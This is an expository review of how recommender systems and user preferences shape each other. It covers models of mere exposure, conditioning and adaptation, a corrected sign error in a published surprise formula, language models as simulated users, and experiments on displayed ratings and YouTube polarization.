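Many experiments on this effect used meaningless images, such as Japanese characters shown to people who can't read them. *The mere exposure effect for consumer products* (Hekkert, Thurgood and Whitfield, 2013) came closer to recommendation by using invented but plausible products. According to Curmei and colleagues, each extra exposure raised attractiveness by an average of 0.2 points on a seven-point scale, but by only 0.03 when the setting drew attention to the product. Ratings rose linearly, whereas the equation predicts smaller increases with each exposure. The experiment therefore supports the direction of the effect better than its exact form.

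Operant conditioning is the tendency to do more of what brings rewards and less of what brings punishments. Curmei and colleagues treat a pleasant surprise as a reward and a disappointment as a punishment:

p_{t+1} = p_t + γ|s_t|(sgn(s_t)v_t − p_t)

The surprise s_t compares the current rating with an average of past ratings weighted towards recent ones, and sgn(s_t) is its sign. A pleasant surprise moves the user towards the item, and a disappointment moves them towards its opposite. The evidence here is less direct, because much of it comes from animals and the closest human example is a simulated online shopping task in which prices and delivery terms influenced people's choice of shop. Curmei and colleagues also acknowledge that the theory concerns behaviour, so applying it to preferences is an extra assumption.

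Hedonic adaptation is the return of happiness to a usual level after a change. The rule pulls the user towards a fixed baseline p̄, whatever the system shows:

p_{t+1} = p_t + γ(p̄ − p_t)

The classic study, *Lottery winners and accident victims* (Brickman, Coates and Janoff-Bulman, 1978), found that 22 major lottery winners were no happier than 22 controls. But it also included 29 people paralyzed in accidents, and Diener, Lucas and Scollon (2006), in *Beyond the Hedonic Treadmill*, calculated that they were about 0.75 standard deviations less happy than the controls, a large difference. They also report that 24% of people in a 17-year German survey ended with a significantly different level of happiness. Lindqvist, Östling and Cesarini (2020), in *Long–Run Effects of Lottery Wealth on Psychological Well–Being*, found that large prizes raised life satisfaction for more than a decade, although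 the effect on happiness was much smaller. A permanently fixed baseline is therefore doubtful even for general well-being, which is different from a taste for some kind of content.

Curmei and colleagues also cite shorter experiments that are closer to recommendation. In one, people's enjoyment of a song fell by 15 points on a 100-point scale between ten seconds and one minute into it. In another, enjoyment of a painting fell by about 12 points over three 15-second viewings. These results suggest that exposure itself reduces enjoyment. The item shown has no effect under the hedonic adaptation rule, so the results are better evidence for a model of boredom.

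Under each of the three rules, the new preference is a weighted average of the old one and a fixed target, which is the item, its opposite or the baseline. Preferences therefore can't grow without limit, which addresses Curmei and colleagues' objection to Jiang and colleagues' model.

### An error in the surprise formula

With r_t the current rating and r̄_t the average of past ratings, the published formula is

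s_t = arctan(r̄_t − r_t)

This makes surprise negative when an item is better than expected. Curmei and colleagues describe the opposite in their explanation of the results, where a user who expects 0 and responds positively has a positive surprise and moves towards the item. The formula should therefore be

s_t = arctan(r_t − r̄_t)

Curmei (2024), in the dissertation *Feedback Driven Dynamics in Socio-Algorithmic Systems*, printed the formula with the same wrong sign.

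Suppose a user's preference is 0.8, the item has a value of 1, and the user expected a rating of 0.3. The actual rating is 0.8, so the corrected surprise is arctan(0.5) = 0.46. With γ = 0.1, the user's preference rises to 0.81. The published formula gives a surprise of −0.46 and lowers the preference to 0.72. The simulated patterns match the corrected version, so the error is probably only in the printed equation.

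The two results also show why disappointments have more influence than pleasant surprises in this model. A pleasant surprise of 0.46 moves the user's preference 4.6% of the way toward the item, and a disappointment of the same size moves it 4.6% of the way toward the item's opposite. This user is 0.2 away from the item and 1.8 away from its opposite, so the disappointment changes the preference nine times as much. Curmei and colleagues noticed this asymmetry in their simulations and suggest that real users may not share it.

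### One set of recommenders, three kinds of user

Curmei and colleagues first simulated users with two-dimensional preferences and a catalogue of 1,000 items. Besides the greedy recommender, they tested one that picked items at random, one that always showed the same item, and several that used softmax selection.

Under mere exposure, the user settled on a single item if the recommender was greedy or always showed the same item. Random recommendations pulled the user in all directions, so their preferences stayed near zero. Softmax selection made preferences wander around the catalogue, because each item drew the user towards it and the system then recommended items near the new position. Favouring high-scoring items more strongly kept preferences further from zero but moved them more slowly.

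Under operant conditioning, the user's preferences rose and fell in cycles. A greedy recommender first shows an item the user likes, and the pleasant surprise strengthens the user's taste for it. The system keeps showing the item, and ratings keep rising until the user's expectations catch up. A rating slightly below expectations then counts as a disappointment and weakens the taste, which lowers the next rating further. Expectations fall more slowly than ratings, so the disappointments continue until the user has almost no preferences left. Once expectations fall far enough, another item can surprise the user and start a new cycle.

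Many of the softmax recommenders produced cycles too, and those that favoured high-scoring items more strongly produced larger and faster cycles. Curmei and colleagues found no such cycles in the psychological research they reviewed. They suggest their formula may be wrong or that psychologists may not have studied this kind of repeated stimulus.

Hedonic adaptation by itself returned the user's preferences to their baseline under every recommender, and when combined with another effect, it limited how far they moved. Even weak adaptation had some effect. If mere exposure has a rate of 0.1 and adaptation a rate of 0.01, the preferences of a user who sees the same item at every step settle at a mixture of 91% item and 9% baseline, instead of matching the item completely.

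Curmei and colleagues propose checking such predictions against data from working recommenders, but they did not do so. They also criticize Carroll and colleagues' simulation for borrowing an economic theory of chosen preferences without discussing whether it applies to recommendation. Their own models have a similar gap, because they treat seeing an item as the same as consuming it.

### Ten showings of the same item

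A one-dimensional example isolates the effect of the preference dynamics. Two users start with preferences of 0.5 and −0.5, and the recommender shows each of them an item of value 1 ten times. The rate is 0.1. The table also includes linear self-reinforcement, p_{t+1} = 1.1p_t, a simple version of the unlimited growth in Jiang and colleagues' model. Hedonic adaptation pulls both users towards 0.2. For operant conditioning, ratings have no noise, the initial expectation is 0, and each past rating has 0.9 times the weight of the next.

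| Rule | From 0.5, after 1 showing | From 0.5, after 10 | From −0.5, after 1 showing | From −0.5, after 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mere exposure | 0.55 | 0.83 | −0.35 | 0.48 |
| Operant conditioning | 0.52 | 0.53 | −0.52 | −0.53 |
| Hedonic adaptation | 0.47 | 0.30 | −0.43 | −0.04 |
| Linear self-reinforcement | 0.55 | 1.30 | −0.55 | −1.30 |

For mere exposure, the remaining gap to the item shrinks by a tenth each time, which gives 1 − 0.5 × 0.9^10 = 0.83. Adaptation gives 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.9^10 = 0.30, and self-reinforcement gives 0.5 × 1.1^10 = 1.30. With identical exposure, the user ends up liking the item more than twice as much as at the start under self-reinforcement, but only three-fifths as much under adaptation.

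A short experiment on people who already like an item could easily miss the difference between mere exposure and self-reinforcement, since both rules raise the first user's preference from 0.5 to 0.55 after one showing. By the fiftieth showing, that preference has levelled off at 1.00 under mere exposure but reached 59 under self-reinforcement. Testing people who start with a dislike would be quicker, because mere exposure immediately weakens the dislike while self-reinforcement strengthens it.

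### Interest that rises and then falls

Listening records suggest that none of these simple rules is enough. In *Discovery Dynamics*, Sguerra, Tran and Hennequin (2022) found that users of the music service Deezer became more interested in new songs over the first few plays and then lost interest. The mere exposure rule can produce the initial rise in interest but not the later decline.

*Ex2Vec* (Sguerra, Tran and Hennequin, 2023) examines this pattern in songs released in August 2022. The researchers grouped listeners' histories with each song by total number of encounters, and counted a play as interest if the person heard more than 80% of the track. At the first encounter, this happened about 62% of the time in every group. Interest then rose and fell in the three groups with 17 to 50 encounters, but declined from the start in the group with 5 to 16. People tend to stop playing a song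 when they lose interest, so grouping by total encounters could produce part of the decline. The researchers had earlier found that interest in classic rock songs, which many listeners already knew, only fell with repetition.

Sguerra and colleagues also object that the mere exposure rule makes every new interest replace an old one, although a person can like both the Beatles and the Rolling Stones. Suppose a user at (1, 0) sees an item at (0, 1) ten times with γ = 0.1. Their preferences move to (0.35, 0.65), so hearing the second kind of music reduces their liking for the first by almost two-thirds. *Ex2Vec* avoids this by changing only the distance between the user and the repeated song, and the change fades with time.

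### Boredom in the matrix factorization model

Kalimeris and colleagues proved that the user's vector grows at every step because users react more strongly than the system predicts. Reversing the sign of the drift turns this into a simple model of boredom, in which users like high-scoring items less than predicted and dislike low-scoring items less than predicted. The recommender and its learning rule stay the same, but the expected update becomes

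u_{t+1} = u_t − η Σ c_x (x · u_t) x

where every c_x is still positive. The squared length of the vector is then

‖u_{t+1}‖² = ‖u_t‖² − 2η Σ c_x (x · u_t)² + η² ‖Σ c_x (x · u_t) x‖²

The middle term shortens the vector and the last term lengthens it, but the last term contains η², so it is the smaller of the two when the learning rate η is small. The vector shrinks whenever η is less than 2/λ, where λ is the largest factor by which Σ c_x x xᵀ can stretch a vector. If the user's sensitivity in this model, γ, is 0.5 and no item vector is longer than 1, then λ is at most 0.58 and the vector shrinks at any learning rate below 3.4.

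In the earlier two-item example, one step of preference amplification moved the user's vector from (0.7, 0) to (0.84, 0.06). From the same starting point, the reversed rule moves it to (0.56, −0.06), which lowers item A's score from 0.70 to 0.56 and item B's from 0.42 to 0.29. With small steps and a varied catalogue, the same recommender now keeps weakening the user's preferences, and the vector shrinks towards zero, where every item has the same chance of being shown.

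Large steps can overshoot. With η = 5 and a single item of length 1, a score of 0.1 becomes −0.17 after one step, so a weak like turns into a stronger dislike.

This version of boredom is crude because a user never regains interest in an item after a break from it. It also keeps the questionable link between the system's estimate and the user's true preferences. In *Rebounding Bandits for Modeling Satiation Effects*, Liu, Kılınç-Karzan and colleagues (2020) model enjoyment that falls with each consecutive showing and recovers while the system shows something else. They prove that a greedy recommender is optimal when enjoyment of every item falls and recovers in the same predictable way. It rotates among items of similar appeal, because each showing makes the others relatively more attractive. If the patterns differ between items, the system has to plan ahead, for example by saving a favourite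 until the user's enjoyment of it has recovered.

### Higher engagement and diversity by moving the user

Curmei and colleagues also showed that a recommender can improve common measures of engagement and diversity by deliberately changing its users' preferences. They measured engagement by average rating and diversity by the entropy of the items consumed. If preferences are fixed, no method has higher entropy than softmax selection at the same average rating.

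Their "persistent" recommender beat softmax selection on both measures when users followed the mere exposure rule. It uses softmax selection too, but only among items that lie in the direction in which the user has just moved. With u_t the system's current estimate of the user's preferences, it shows an item v only if

v · (u_t − u_{t−1}) > 0

Suppose the estimate has moved from (1, 0) to (0.9, 0.3). An item at (1, 0.1) scores 0.93, but the rule excludes it because it would pull the user back. An item at (0.8, 0.6) scores lower, at 0.90, but is eligible because it would pull the user further in the same direction.

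Repeating this leads the user in a circle around the catalogue, so consumption becomes more diverse even though the system withholds about half the catalogue at any moment. Ratings are probably higher because items from all sides would pull a mere-exposure user's preference vector back towards zero, while items from one side keep it long.

Entropy over a whole run cannot distinguish this from ordinary variety. Someone who hears only jazz for a month, then only folk, then only metal has the same entropy as someone who mixes the three equally every day. Curmei and colleagues call the deliberate changes arguably undesirable and conclude that engagement and diversity are not enough to judge a recommender whose users can change. They demonstrated the method in only two dimensions, where moving in a circle covers much of the catalogue, and it might work less well in higher dimensions.

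### Which findings survive a change of rule

In an experiment by Leqi and colleagues, even the order in which people rated comics affected their ratings, so it isn't safe to assume by default that preferences are fixed. Each finding therefore needs to be checked under several models of preference change.

Shared content no longer polarizes users under the mere-exposure model. With γ = 0.1, the distance between any two users shrinks by a tenth each time they both see the same item, even if one likes it and the other doesn't. But polarization can persist if one reverses the geometric rule of Hązła and colleagues, so that an item weakens the part of the preference that lies along it and the rescaling strengthens the rest.

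For example, suppose a user is 60° from an item and the reversed rule has η = 0.5. The rule halves the part of the preference along the item, which moves the user to 74° from the item. Under the original rule with η = 1, an item at right angles to the first would move the user to the same place. So with two topics and random items from all directions, the reversed rule is equivalent to the original one with every item turned by 90°, and the population still splits.

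In the table, self-limiting change means users' preferences move toward an item or a baseline in ever smaller steps, as in mere exposure and hedonic adaptation. Reversed change means exposure weakens existing likes and dislikes. "Likely" marks an inference from the models, not a simulated result.

| Finding | Assumption it needs | Fixed preferences | Self-limiting change | Reversed change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
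| Retraining makes consumption more alike (Chaney and colleagues) | Users favour items near the top of the list | Survives | Likely, since shared lists also pull tastes together | Untested |
| Recommendations concentrate demand on hits (Fleder and Hosanagar) | The recommender favours popular products and users follow it | Survives | Likely | Survives for the basic recommender, but not the discounting one |
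| Interest in an item becomes permanently extreme (Jiang and colleagues) | Clicks raise interest without limit | Fails | Fails | Fails; interest keeps returning to zero |
| The user's vector keeps growing (Kalimeris and colleagues) | Users react more strongly than the system predicts | Fails once the estimate is correct | Fails; any growth has a limit | Fails; the vector shrinks if steps are small |
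| Shared content splits a population (Hązła and colleagues) | The same item attracts some users and repels others | Fails | Fails | Survives with two topics and preferences of fixed length |
| One slightly liked item eventually earns near-perfect ratings (Dean and Morgenstern) | Users move towards what they like | Fails | Survives under mere exposure, but not hedonic adaptation | Fails |
| Selection favours recommenders that change their audience (Krueger and colleagues) | Changed audiences are easier to predict | Possible only through changes in who visits | Likely, while users can still move | Untested |
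| A long-horizon recommender polarizes users to gain clicks (Evans and Kasirzadeh) | Opposing content strengthens tastes, and stronger tastes bring more clicks | Fails | Survives the simulation's 75% cap, but not mere exposure | Fails, though withholding favourites may pay |
| A penalty keeps users closer to a chosen baseline (Carroll and colleagues) | The platform can predict how recommendations change users | Nothing to penalize | Likely | Untested |

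## Language models as simulated users

Most of the simulations so far need a written rule for how preferences change. Some researchers instead give a language model a description of a user and a list of recommendations, and have it pick an item as that user might. *User Behavior Simulation with Large Language Model based Agents* (2023) introduced RecAgent, which *Quantifying the Potential to Escape Filter Bubbles* (2025) describes as the earliest such system for recommendation. *On Generative Agents in Recommendation* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) followed with Agent4Rec, whose 1,000 simulated film viewers also rate films and decide when to leave.

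### How a prompt replaces the equations

In these systems, a written profile replaces the preference vector and usually summarizes a real person's past purchases or ratings. The program puts the profile into a prompt with the user's recent choices and the items on offer, and the language model returns a choice, often with a rating or a reason. The program then saves the choice in a memory that it includes in later prompts. The language model normally stays the same, so a simulated user can change only through the text in its prompts.

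The main advantage of using a language model as a simulated user is that it can respond to content. A hand-written model represents a film as a few numbers, whereas a language model can take the film's title and description as input, and can rate a new film that has no ratings yet. The researcher also doesn't have to decide in advance whether repetition makes users attached or bored.

### A closed loop with generative recommenders

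Yang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Do Generative Recommenders Deepen the Information Cocoon?*, used language models as simulated users to study generative recommenders, a newer type of system that represents each item as a short sequence of codes. It produces the codes of the next item one at a time, much as a language model produces words. Traditional recommenders instead give each item its own vector and score every candidate.

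For example, a computer mouse might have the codes 12–87–203 and a keyboard 12–40–9. Once the recommender has produced 12, it can recommend only items whose codes start with 12. If it keeps producing the same first code, users won't see items that start with any other code. But related items share codes, so what the recommender learns about one can help the others get shown. It isn't obvious in advance which effect will be larger.

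Yang and colleagues built a simulation called RecLoop from Amazon records of 4,905 buyers of office products and 19,412 buyers of toys and games. The real histories averaged 10.9 and 8.6 items, and a language model turned each into a first-person profile of 200 to 300 words. The simulation then ran for 15 cycles:

1. The recommender shows each user five items.
2. Qwen3-8B, a small open language model, reads the user's profile, their choices from the last five cycles and descriptions of the five items. It picks one item or none.
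3. The choice joins the user's history, and the recommender retrains on everyone's histories.
4. After every fifth cycle, the language model reviews the user's history and updates the profile, keeping the original as an anchor.

The study compared two traditional recommenders, SASRec and Mamba4Rec, with two generative ones, TIGER and OneRec. The table shows how much users' lists overlapped in the last cycle, and how unevenly exposure was spread over the toy catalogue in the first and last cycles.

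| Measure | SASRec | Mamba4Rec | TIGER | OneRec |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average Jaccard index, office products | 0.223 | 0.138 | 0.108 | 0.064 |
| Average Jaccard index, toys and games | 0.050 | 0.037 | 0.014 | 0.057 |
| Gini coefficient, toys and games | 0.598 to 0.907 | 0.569 to 0.760 | 0.933 to 0.970 | 0.903 to 0.916 |

Two lists of five have a Jaccard index of 0.11 if they share one item and 0.25 if they share two. The entropy of the product categories shown to each user also fell in nearly every case, and the initial drop was sharpest under the traditional recommenders. The exception was OneRec on the most fine-grained toy categories, where entropy stayed 49% to 57% above its starting level.

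Yang and colleagues conclude that generative recommenders are generally less prone to narrowing. The office results support this, but the toy results are mixed. OneRec ended with the most overlap between users, and both generative recommenders ended with more concentrated exposure than either traditional one. Most of that concentration was already present in the first cycle, so the loop added less than it did under the traditional recommenders.

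All four recommenders ended with Gini coefficients between 0.966 and 0.993 on office products. With 2,420 products, a coefficient of 0.993 is equivalent to showing 17 of them equally often and the rest never, and 0.966 is equivalent to showing 82 that way.

On office products, the entropy of TIGER's first code fell by 54%, compared with 40% for the second and 13% for the third. The ten most common first codes grew from 27% to 87% of its recommendations. TIGER therefore still varied its recommendations, but mostly within a few regions of the catalogue. OneRec's entropy fell less overall and more evenly across the three codes, by 18%, 19% and 13%.

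TIGER lost more variety on office products when its codes came from purchase patterns than when they came from product descriptions, perhaps because purchase patterns carry popularity bias into the codes. For OneRec on toys, the finer codes lost more variety when they came from product descriptions. Model size also made a difference on toys. The largest OneRec, with 3 billion parameters, was still using 233 of 256 possible third codes at the end, while the smallest, with 0.5 billion, used 70.

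Yang and colleagues ran each configuration once and did not calibrate the users against real behaviour, so small differences between recommenders may not be reliable. They also measured only exposure. The users' profiles could change, but the study doesn't report by how much, so its results concern filter bubbles and not echo chambers.

### Where the preference dynamics come from

By the end of RecLoop, a user who always picked something had 15 simulated choices and about 9 or 11 real ones. The recommender was therefore learning largely from the language model, whose behaviour depends on several assumptions about how people change.

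Some of these assumptions are in the prompt. Yang and colleagues instruct the model to make decisions "consistent with your persona and previous interactions", which may work like self-reinforcement because each choice becomes a reason for similar ones. Others are in the memory rule. The five-cycle window sets how long a recent choice remains available to the model, and the original profile acts somewhat like the fixed baseline in hedonic adaptation, though nobody has specified how strongly it influences later choices. The rest come from the model's training data, which includes much writing about how people shop and what bores them. None of these assumptions is an estimate of how recommendations change people.

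*SimTok* (Sukiennik, Wang and colleagues, 2025), an experiment with simulated short-video users, suggests how much results can depend on the prompt. It connected 20 language-model users to a matrix factorization recommender. The variety of categories they watched fell sharply and then partly recovered when their profiles gave a reason for watching, such as entertainment or escapism, but fell and stayed low when the profiles gave personality scores instead. With only 20 users, chance may explain some of the difference.

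In the first version, satisfaction fell and recovered along with variety. Sukiennik and colleagues attribute this to boredom, which they had not written into the simulation as an equation. Language-model users are appealing because they can produce such effects without an explicit rule, but the model could be reproducing a common belief about boredom without matching when or how strongly real viewers feel it.

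Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioral Trait Leaks into Preferences*, tested a single trait more carefully. Agent4Rec's profiles describe how active each user is, which is supposed to affect only how long they browse. When Kim and colleagues changed this trait from low to high, keeping the users and film recommendations the same, average satisfaction rose from 3.18 to 7.44 out of 10. Even when most of the good recommendations were replaced with bad ones, the highly active users gave 6.51. Among real MovieLens users, more active people tend to give lower ratings.

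To fix this, they told the model whether each page of recommendations met the user's usual standard, and made the simulated user leave after two poor pages in a row. The change made satisfaction scores more reliable but put a hand-written rule back into the simulation.

### Do they choose what people choose?

Simple tests give moderately encouraging results. *SimUSER* (2025) compared how well simulated users could identify which of 20 films a real person had watched. When the person had watched half the films, Agent4Rec was right 69% of the time and RecAgent 58%, compared with 50% for guessing. But Zhang and colleagues found that Agent4Rec's users picked about the same number of films however few the person had watched. When the person had watched only one film in ten, 21% of the picks were correct.

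Predicting each step of a real visit is much harder. Lu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLM Agents Simulate Multi-Turn Human Behavior?*, used 31,865 Amazon shopping sessions. Given everything the shopper had seen and done so far, the best prompted model predicted the exact next action 11.86% of the time. Training a smaller model on real sessions, with invented reasoning added, raised this to 17.26%. These figures are better than they look because a web page offers many possible clicks, but the study doesn't show how well a person could predict the same actions.

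Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Real-world Human Behavior Simulation*, collected three months of activity by 200 users of the Chinese video platform Kuaishou and asked 11 language models to predict what these users did next. The best model, Claude Opus 4.5, scored 44.55 out of 100, and three human annotators averaged 56.11 on a sample of the tasks. Much of the shortfall therefore reflects how hard people are to predict. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do better.

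The same study also gives some of the best evidence in favour of language-model users, because it shows that they use individual histories. Given a user's own history, one model had a 67% chance of ranking an action the user took above one they didn't. With someone else's history, this fell to 49%, no better than guessing.

In a feedback loop, errors in the same direction do more harm than random ones, because the recommender learns from them at every retraining. Users simulated by language models tend to be more active than real users. Tang, Mi and colleagues (2026) compared several systems with real sessions on an East Asian shopping site in *Towards Faithful Simulation of Human Shopping Behavior*.

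| | Add-to-cart rate | Purchase rate |
|---|---|---|
| Real shoppers | 16% | 14% |
| RecAgent | 80% | 64% |
| Agent4Rec | 55% | 31% |
| RecVerse, trained on real sessions | 20% | 5% |

Tang and colleagues' own system, RecVerse, views screenshots of the pages. Its training rewards it for matching the number of actions in real sessions, so its more realistic add-to-cart rate is partly a result of this training, and it still buys too little. Human judges found real sessions more convincing than RecVerse's in 74% of comparisons.

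### Variety between users and change over time

Language-model users are also too alike, which is a serious problem for studying homogenization. Chen and colleagues measured how much each person's behaviour varied between different parts of their history, and divided this by how much people differed from one another. The ratio was 0.29 for real users and between 0.7 and 0.87 for simulated ones. At a ratio of 1, two different people would be no easier to tell apart than two samples of the same person's behaviour. If simulated users start out this similar, some of the overlap between users in a closed loop will come from the language model and not the recommender. Comparing recommenders on the same simulated users, as in RecLoop, reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, since some recommenders may respond more strongly to uniform feedback.

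There is less evidence about change over time. Xu and Chan (2025), in *Temporal-Aware User Behaviour Simulation with Large Language Models for Recommender Systems*, note that most users simulated by language models have static profiles, and propose updating them as new behaviour comes in. *Beyond Offline A/B Testing* (2026) instead gives simulated users an invented daily life. This made their choices more realistic, but the paper acknowledges that the invented situations may miss abrupt changes in preference.

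Chen and colleagues compared the topics that interested people on consecutive days. On average, 63% of the topics from each pair of days appeared on only one of them for Kuaishou users, compared with 17% in a synthetic dataset. However, the synthetic data came from long conversations rather than a recommender simulation, so the difference may partly reflect the kind of activity. Giving models longer histories, by extending the prompt from 16,000 to 128,000 tokens (pieces of text), didn't consistently improve their predictions.

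Simulated users also lose interest less often than real ones. Liang Chen (2026), in *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away*, studied 2,790 conversations between an automated sales agent and customers of a Chinese matchmaking service. At selected points, a language model read the real conversation so far and wrote the customer's next message. Among customers who didn't end up buying, 25.1% of the real messages showed resistance, compared with 13.5% of the simulated ones. Telling the model that it could be uninterested or impatient made its messages less eager on average, but too negative when it simulated customers who did buy. Although the study covered sales conversations, a recommender simulation whose users rarely lose interest would also miss the boredom and departures that limit a real feedback loop.

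These tests compare language models with people's behavior under the recommendations they actually received. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their benchmark doesn't include closed-loop interaction. A model could predict a person's next click from their real history and still be wrong about how their tastes would have developed with different recommendations.

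## Checking the simulations against people

Researchers can compare users simulated by language models with recorded behaviour, but most of those simulated with hand-written rules have not been tested this way. Winecoff and colleagues propose judging these simulations by the standards of experiments. They contrast a working hydraulic model of San Francisco Bay with Thomas Schelling's model of segregation. The US Army Corps of Engineers built the bay model in the 1950s, calibrated it with measurements from the bay, and used it to test a proposed dam. Schelling's model hardly resembles a real city, and shows only that people's preference for similar neighbours can be enough to segregate a neighbourhood.

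Most recommender simulations are closer to Schelling's model. Their value lies in changing one thing at a time, which requires clearly defined outcomes and full reporting. Winecoff and colleagues found problems with both. They compared four simulations of filter bubbles. Chaney and colleagues measured the overlap between pairs of users, and Aridor, Goncalves and Sikdar mainly measured the distance between items that one user consumed in succession. Jiang and colleagues measured how far a user's interests had moved. Mansoury and colleagues compared users' initial and current genre mixes with the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

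Σ p log₂(p/q)

where p is a genre's initial share and q its current share. A user who goes from an even split between two genres to 80–20 scores 0.32 bits, and one who goes from 80–20 to an even split scores 0.28. The measure therefore detects change but hardly distinguishes narrowing from broadening.

Winecoff and colleagues also spent months replicating two published simulations, including one by Chaney and colleagues, even though both reports were detailed. They recommend standard implementations, open code and a few core measures for every study. These would make it easier to explain why two simulations disagree, but not to tell which one is closer to how people behave.

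### Offline scores and simulated users

Developers usually choose a recommender by its score on recorded data. Krauth and colleagues tested this practice on simulated users. They scored eleven recommenders offline, ran them in six environments, and measured the average rating of the recommended items. One offline score was the typical size of the prediction errors. Another, called nDCG, is higher when the items that users rate best are near the top of the list. Both scores predicted the simulated ratings in all six environments, although beyond a certain point a higher nDCG brought little improvement in ratings.

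The offline data came from random pairs of users and items, so no earlier recommender had influenced them. Real logs are rarely collected this way. The result therefore doesn't contradict the evidence that algorithmic confounding distorts offline tests.

Offline scores also failed to capture changes in preference. A recommender that showed everyone the highest-rated items had almost the same nDCG as one that predicted ratings at random. The two also performed about equally well in the simulation when users' preferences were fixed. But when users came to like the topics they saw, the popularity recommender did much better. Average liking for each topic started at about 3 out of 5 and ended above 4.5 for two topics. Ratings were higher because users' preferences had changed, which no test on the original data could have predicted.

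Krauth and colleagues warn that success in simulation doesn't guarantee success on a real platform, but they treat failure in simulation as strong evidence against a system. The strength of that evidence depends on why the system failed. For example, CF-NADE, a neural recommender, did much worse when simulated preferences changed than when they were fixed. This counts against it only if real preferences change in a similar way.

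### Displayed ratings and stated preferences

In experiments, researchers can ask people directly what they like. Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues (2013), in *Do recommender systems manipulate consumer preferences?*, tested whether seeing a predicted rating influences the rating a person gives. In one experiment, about 200 people watched the same episode of a situation comedy and rated it out of five stars. Some first saw an invented prediction of how they would rate it. The average rating was 2.78 among those who saw a prediction of 1.5 stars, 3.48 among those who saw 4.5, and 3.22 among those who saw no prediction. When the researchers described the system as an early version still under test, the gap between the high and low groups shrank from 0.70 to 0.25 and was no longer statistically significant.

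In another experiment, 61 people rated jokes shown with predictions from a working recommender. The researchers had raised or lowered many of these predictions by up to 1.5 stars. Each star of adjustment moved people's ratings by about 0.35 stars in the same direction.

*Recommender systems, ground truth, and preference pollution* (Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues, 2022) reviews this and later work, and reports similar effects for films, television, songs and jokes. Raising a song's displayed rating by one star increased what people would pay for it by almost 20%, even when they had to listen to a sample first. The researchers also tried seven ways of displaying predictions, and none removed the effect on ratings.

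These results don't establish that people's tastes changed. In the comedy experiment, the effect was about the same whether the prediction appeared before or after the episode. A prediction that appears afterward can't change the experience of watching, so the effect probably arises when people turn that experience into a rating. According to the review, little research has examined whether the effect persists, even for a day. Lists of top recommendations without displayed ratings produced no detectable shift, which matters because many of the simulated recommenders show items without ratings.

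The closest match among the simulations is Kalimeris and colleagues' model, in which the system's score influences what the user likes. The simulated users react more strongly than the system predicts, so the loop amplifies preferences. In the joke experiment, people moved only about a third of the way towards an altered prediction, which would make the loop correct itself. Suppose someone would give an item 3 stars without seeing a prediction, but the system shows them a prediction of 4.5. They rate it 3 + 0.35 × 1.5 = 3.53. If the system uses each rating as its next prediction and the person keeps rating the item again, the error falls from 1.5 to 0.53, then to 0.18 and 0.06.

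If a platform always displayed its estimate plus one star, the estimate would settle 0.54 stars too high. Adomavicius and colleagues leave open whether such biases accumulate over time. This calculation suggests they would stay limited, provided the pull remains at 0.35 and the person's underlying taste doesn't change.

### YouTube recommendations and political opinions

The largest experiments on opinion come from Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*. The team, which included Chaney and Stewart, who co-wrote the original homogenization study, recruited 8,883 Americans for four experiments on a site that resembled YouTube. One was about gun control and three were about the minimum wage.

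In the first three experiments, participants answered a survey, returned about a week later, and watched an opening video for or against the policy. They then chose each next video from four recommendations, watching up to five videos in total. A slanted system offered three videos on the same side as the last one watched and one on the other side, while a balanced system offered two from each side. Participants watched for 23 minutes on average, then answered the survey again.

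The slanted system forms a small feedback loop, because each choice sets the slant of the next list. If people chose at random, their chance of picking a video on the same side as the opening one would be 75% for the first choice, then 62.5%, 56% and 53%. The average is about 62%, compared with 50% under the balanced system. In practice, the slanted system raised the share of like-minded videos by 6 percentage points among liberals and 12 among conservatives.

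Opinions hardly moved. On a scale from 0 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative), most differences between the two systems were indistinguishable from zero. The two exceptions came from the same minimum-wage experiment, where the slanted system moved conservatives 0.03 to the right and moderates who started with a conservative video 0.05 to the right. The experiments could reliably detect effects of 0.02 to 0.04. An effect of 0.04 equals 16% of people moving one step on every five-point question.

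The fourth experiment assigned people a fixed sequence of videos instead of letting them choose. Sequences that became more extreme had no detectable effect compared with sequences that stayed at the same level of extremity. Moderates did respond modestly to which side the videos took.

In the geometric model of Hązła and colleagues, a video and its exact opposite have the same effect on a viewer. Slanted and balanced lists could therefore polarize people equally, and comparing them would then show no difference. The model also implies that the side a video takes shouldn't matter, but in these results it did matter among moderates. This is modest evidence that people move towards what they watch.

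The mere exposure rule gives a different prediction. Suppose each video is at one end of the scale and moves the viewer's opinion a tenth of the way towards that end. The extra like-minded videos that people chose would then shift opinions by about 0.02 to 0.04 in one session, which is close to the smallest effect the experiments could detect. If each video moved opinions only a hundredth of the way, the shift would be about a tenth as large, too small for the experiments to detect. But after about 60 similar sessions at this slower rate, the two groups would be about 0.05 to 0.10 apart, as long as nothing pulled their opinions back.

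Liu and colleagues therefore acknowledge that they can't rule out effects from months or years of exposure, or effects on a small, susceptible group. Their recommendations also weren't personalized to each viewer's history. A simulation in which opinions drift for years doesn't show whether these long-term effects occur, because its author chose how far each video moves people and how quickly the effect fades. The experiments do make it unlikely that somewhat more slanted recommendations have large, immediate effects, at least on these two issues.

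### Automated accounts and real viewers

Studies of YouTube appear to disagree about whether its recommendations lead people to extreme content. One audit that Liu and colleagues review used 100,000 automated accounts to simulate users. The researchers argued that YouTube directed right-wing users to extreme content, though the videos became only slightly more extreme along a chain of recommendations. Studies of real people's browsing found that viewers often reached radical videos through links on other sites, and that people who watched extreme channels tended to subscribe to them already.

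Ribeiro, Veselovsky and West (2023), in *The Amplification Paradox in Recommender Systems*, ask how a recommender can favour extreme content without driving its consumption. They answer with an agent-based model of 600 users, ordered from left to right, and 600 items in five topics. There are 75 far-left, 125 left, 200 centre, 125 right and 75 far-right items. An item's utility to user i is

m = c · C(n, i) · B(i + a, n − i + b) / B(a, b)

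where n is the number of users, C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i of them, and B is the beta function, a standard way to build curves of different shapes. The constants a, b and c differ by topic. For far-right items, utility rises roughly with the fifteenth power of the user's position, so only users near the right-hand end value them much. For ordinary right-wing items, it rises roughly with the fourth power. The left is a mirror image, and centre items appeal to almost everyone.

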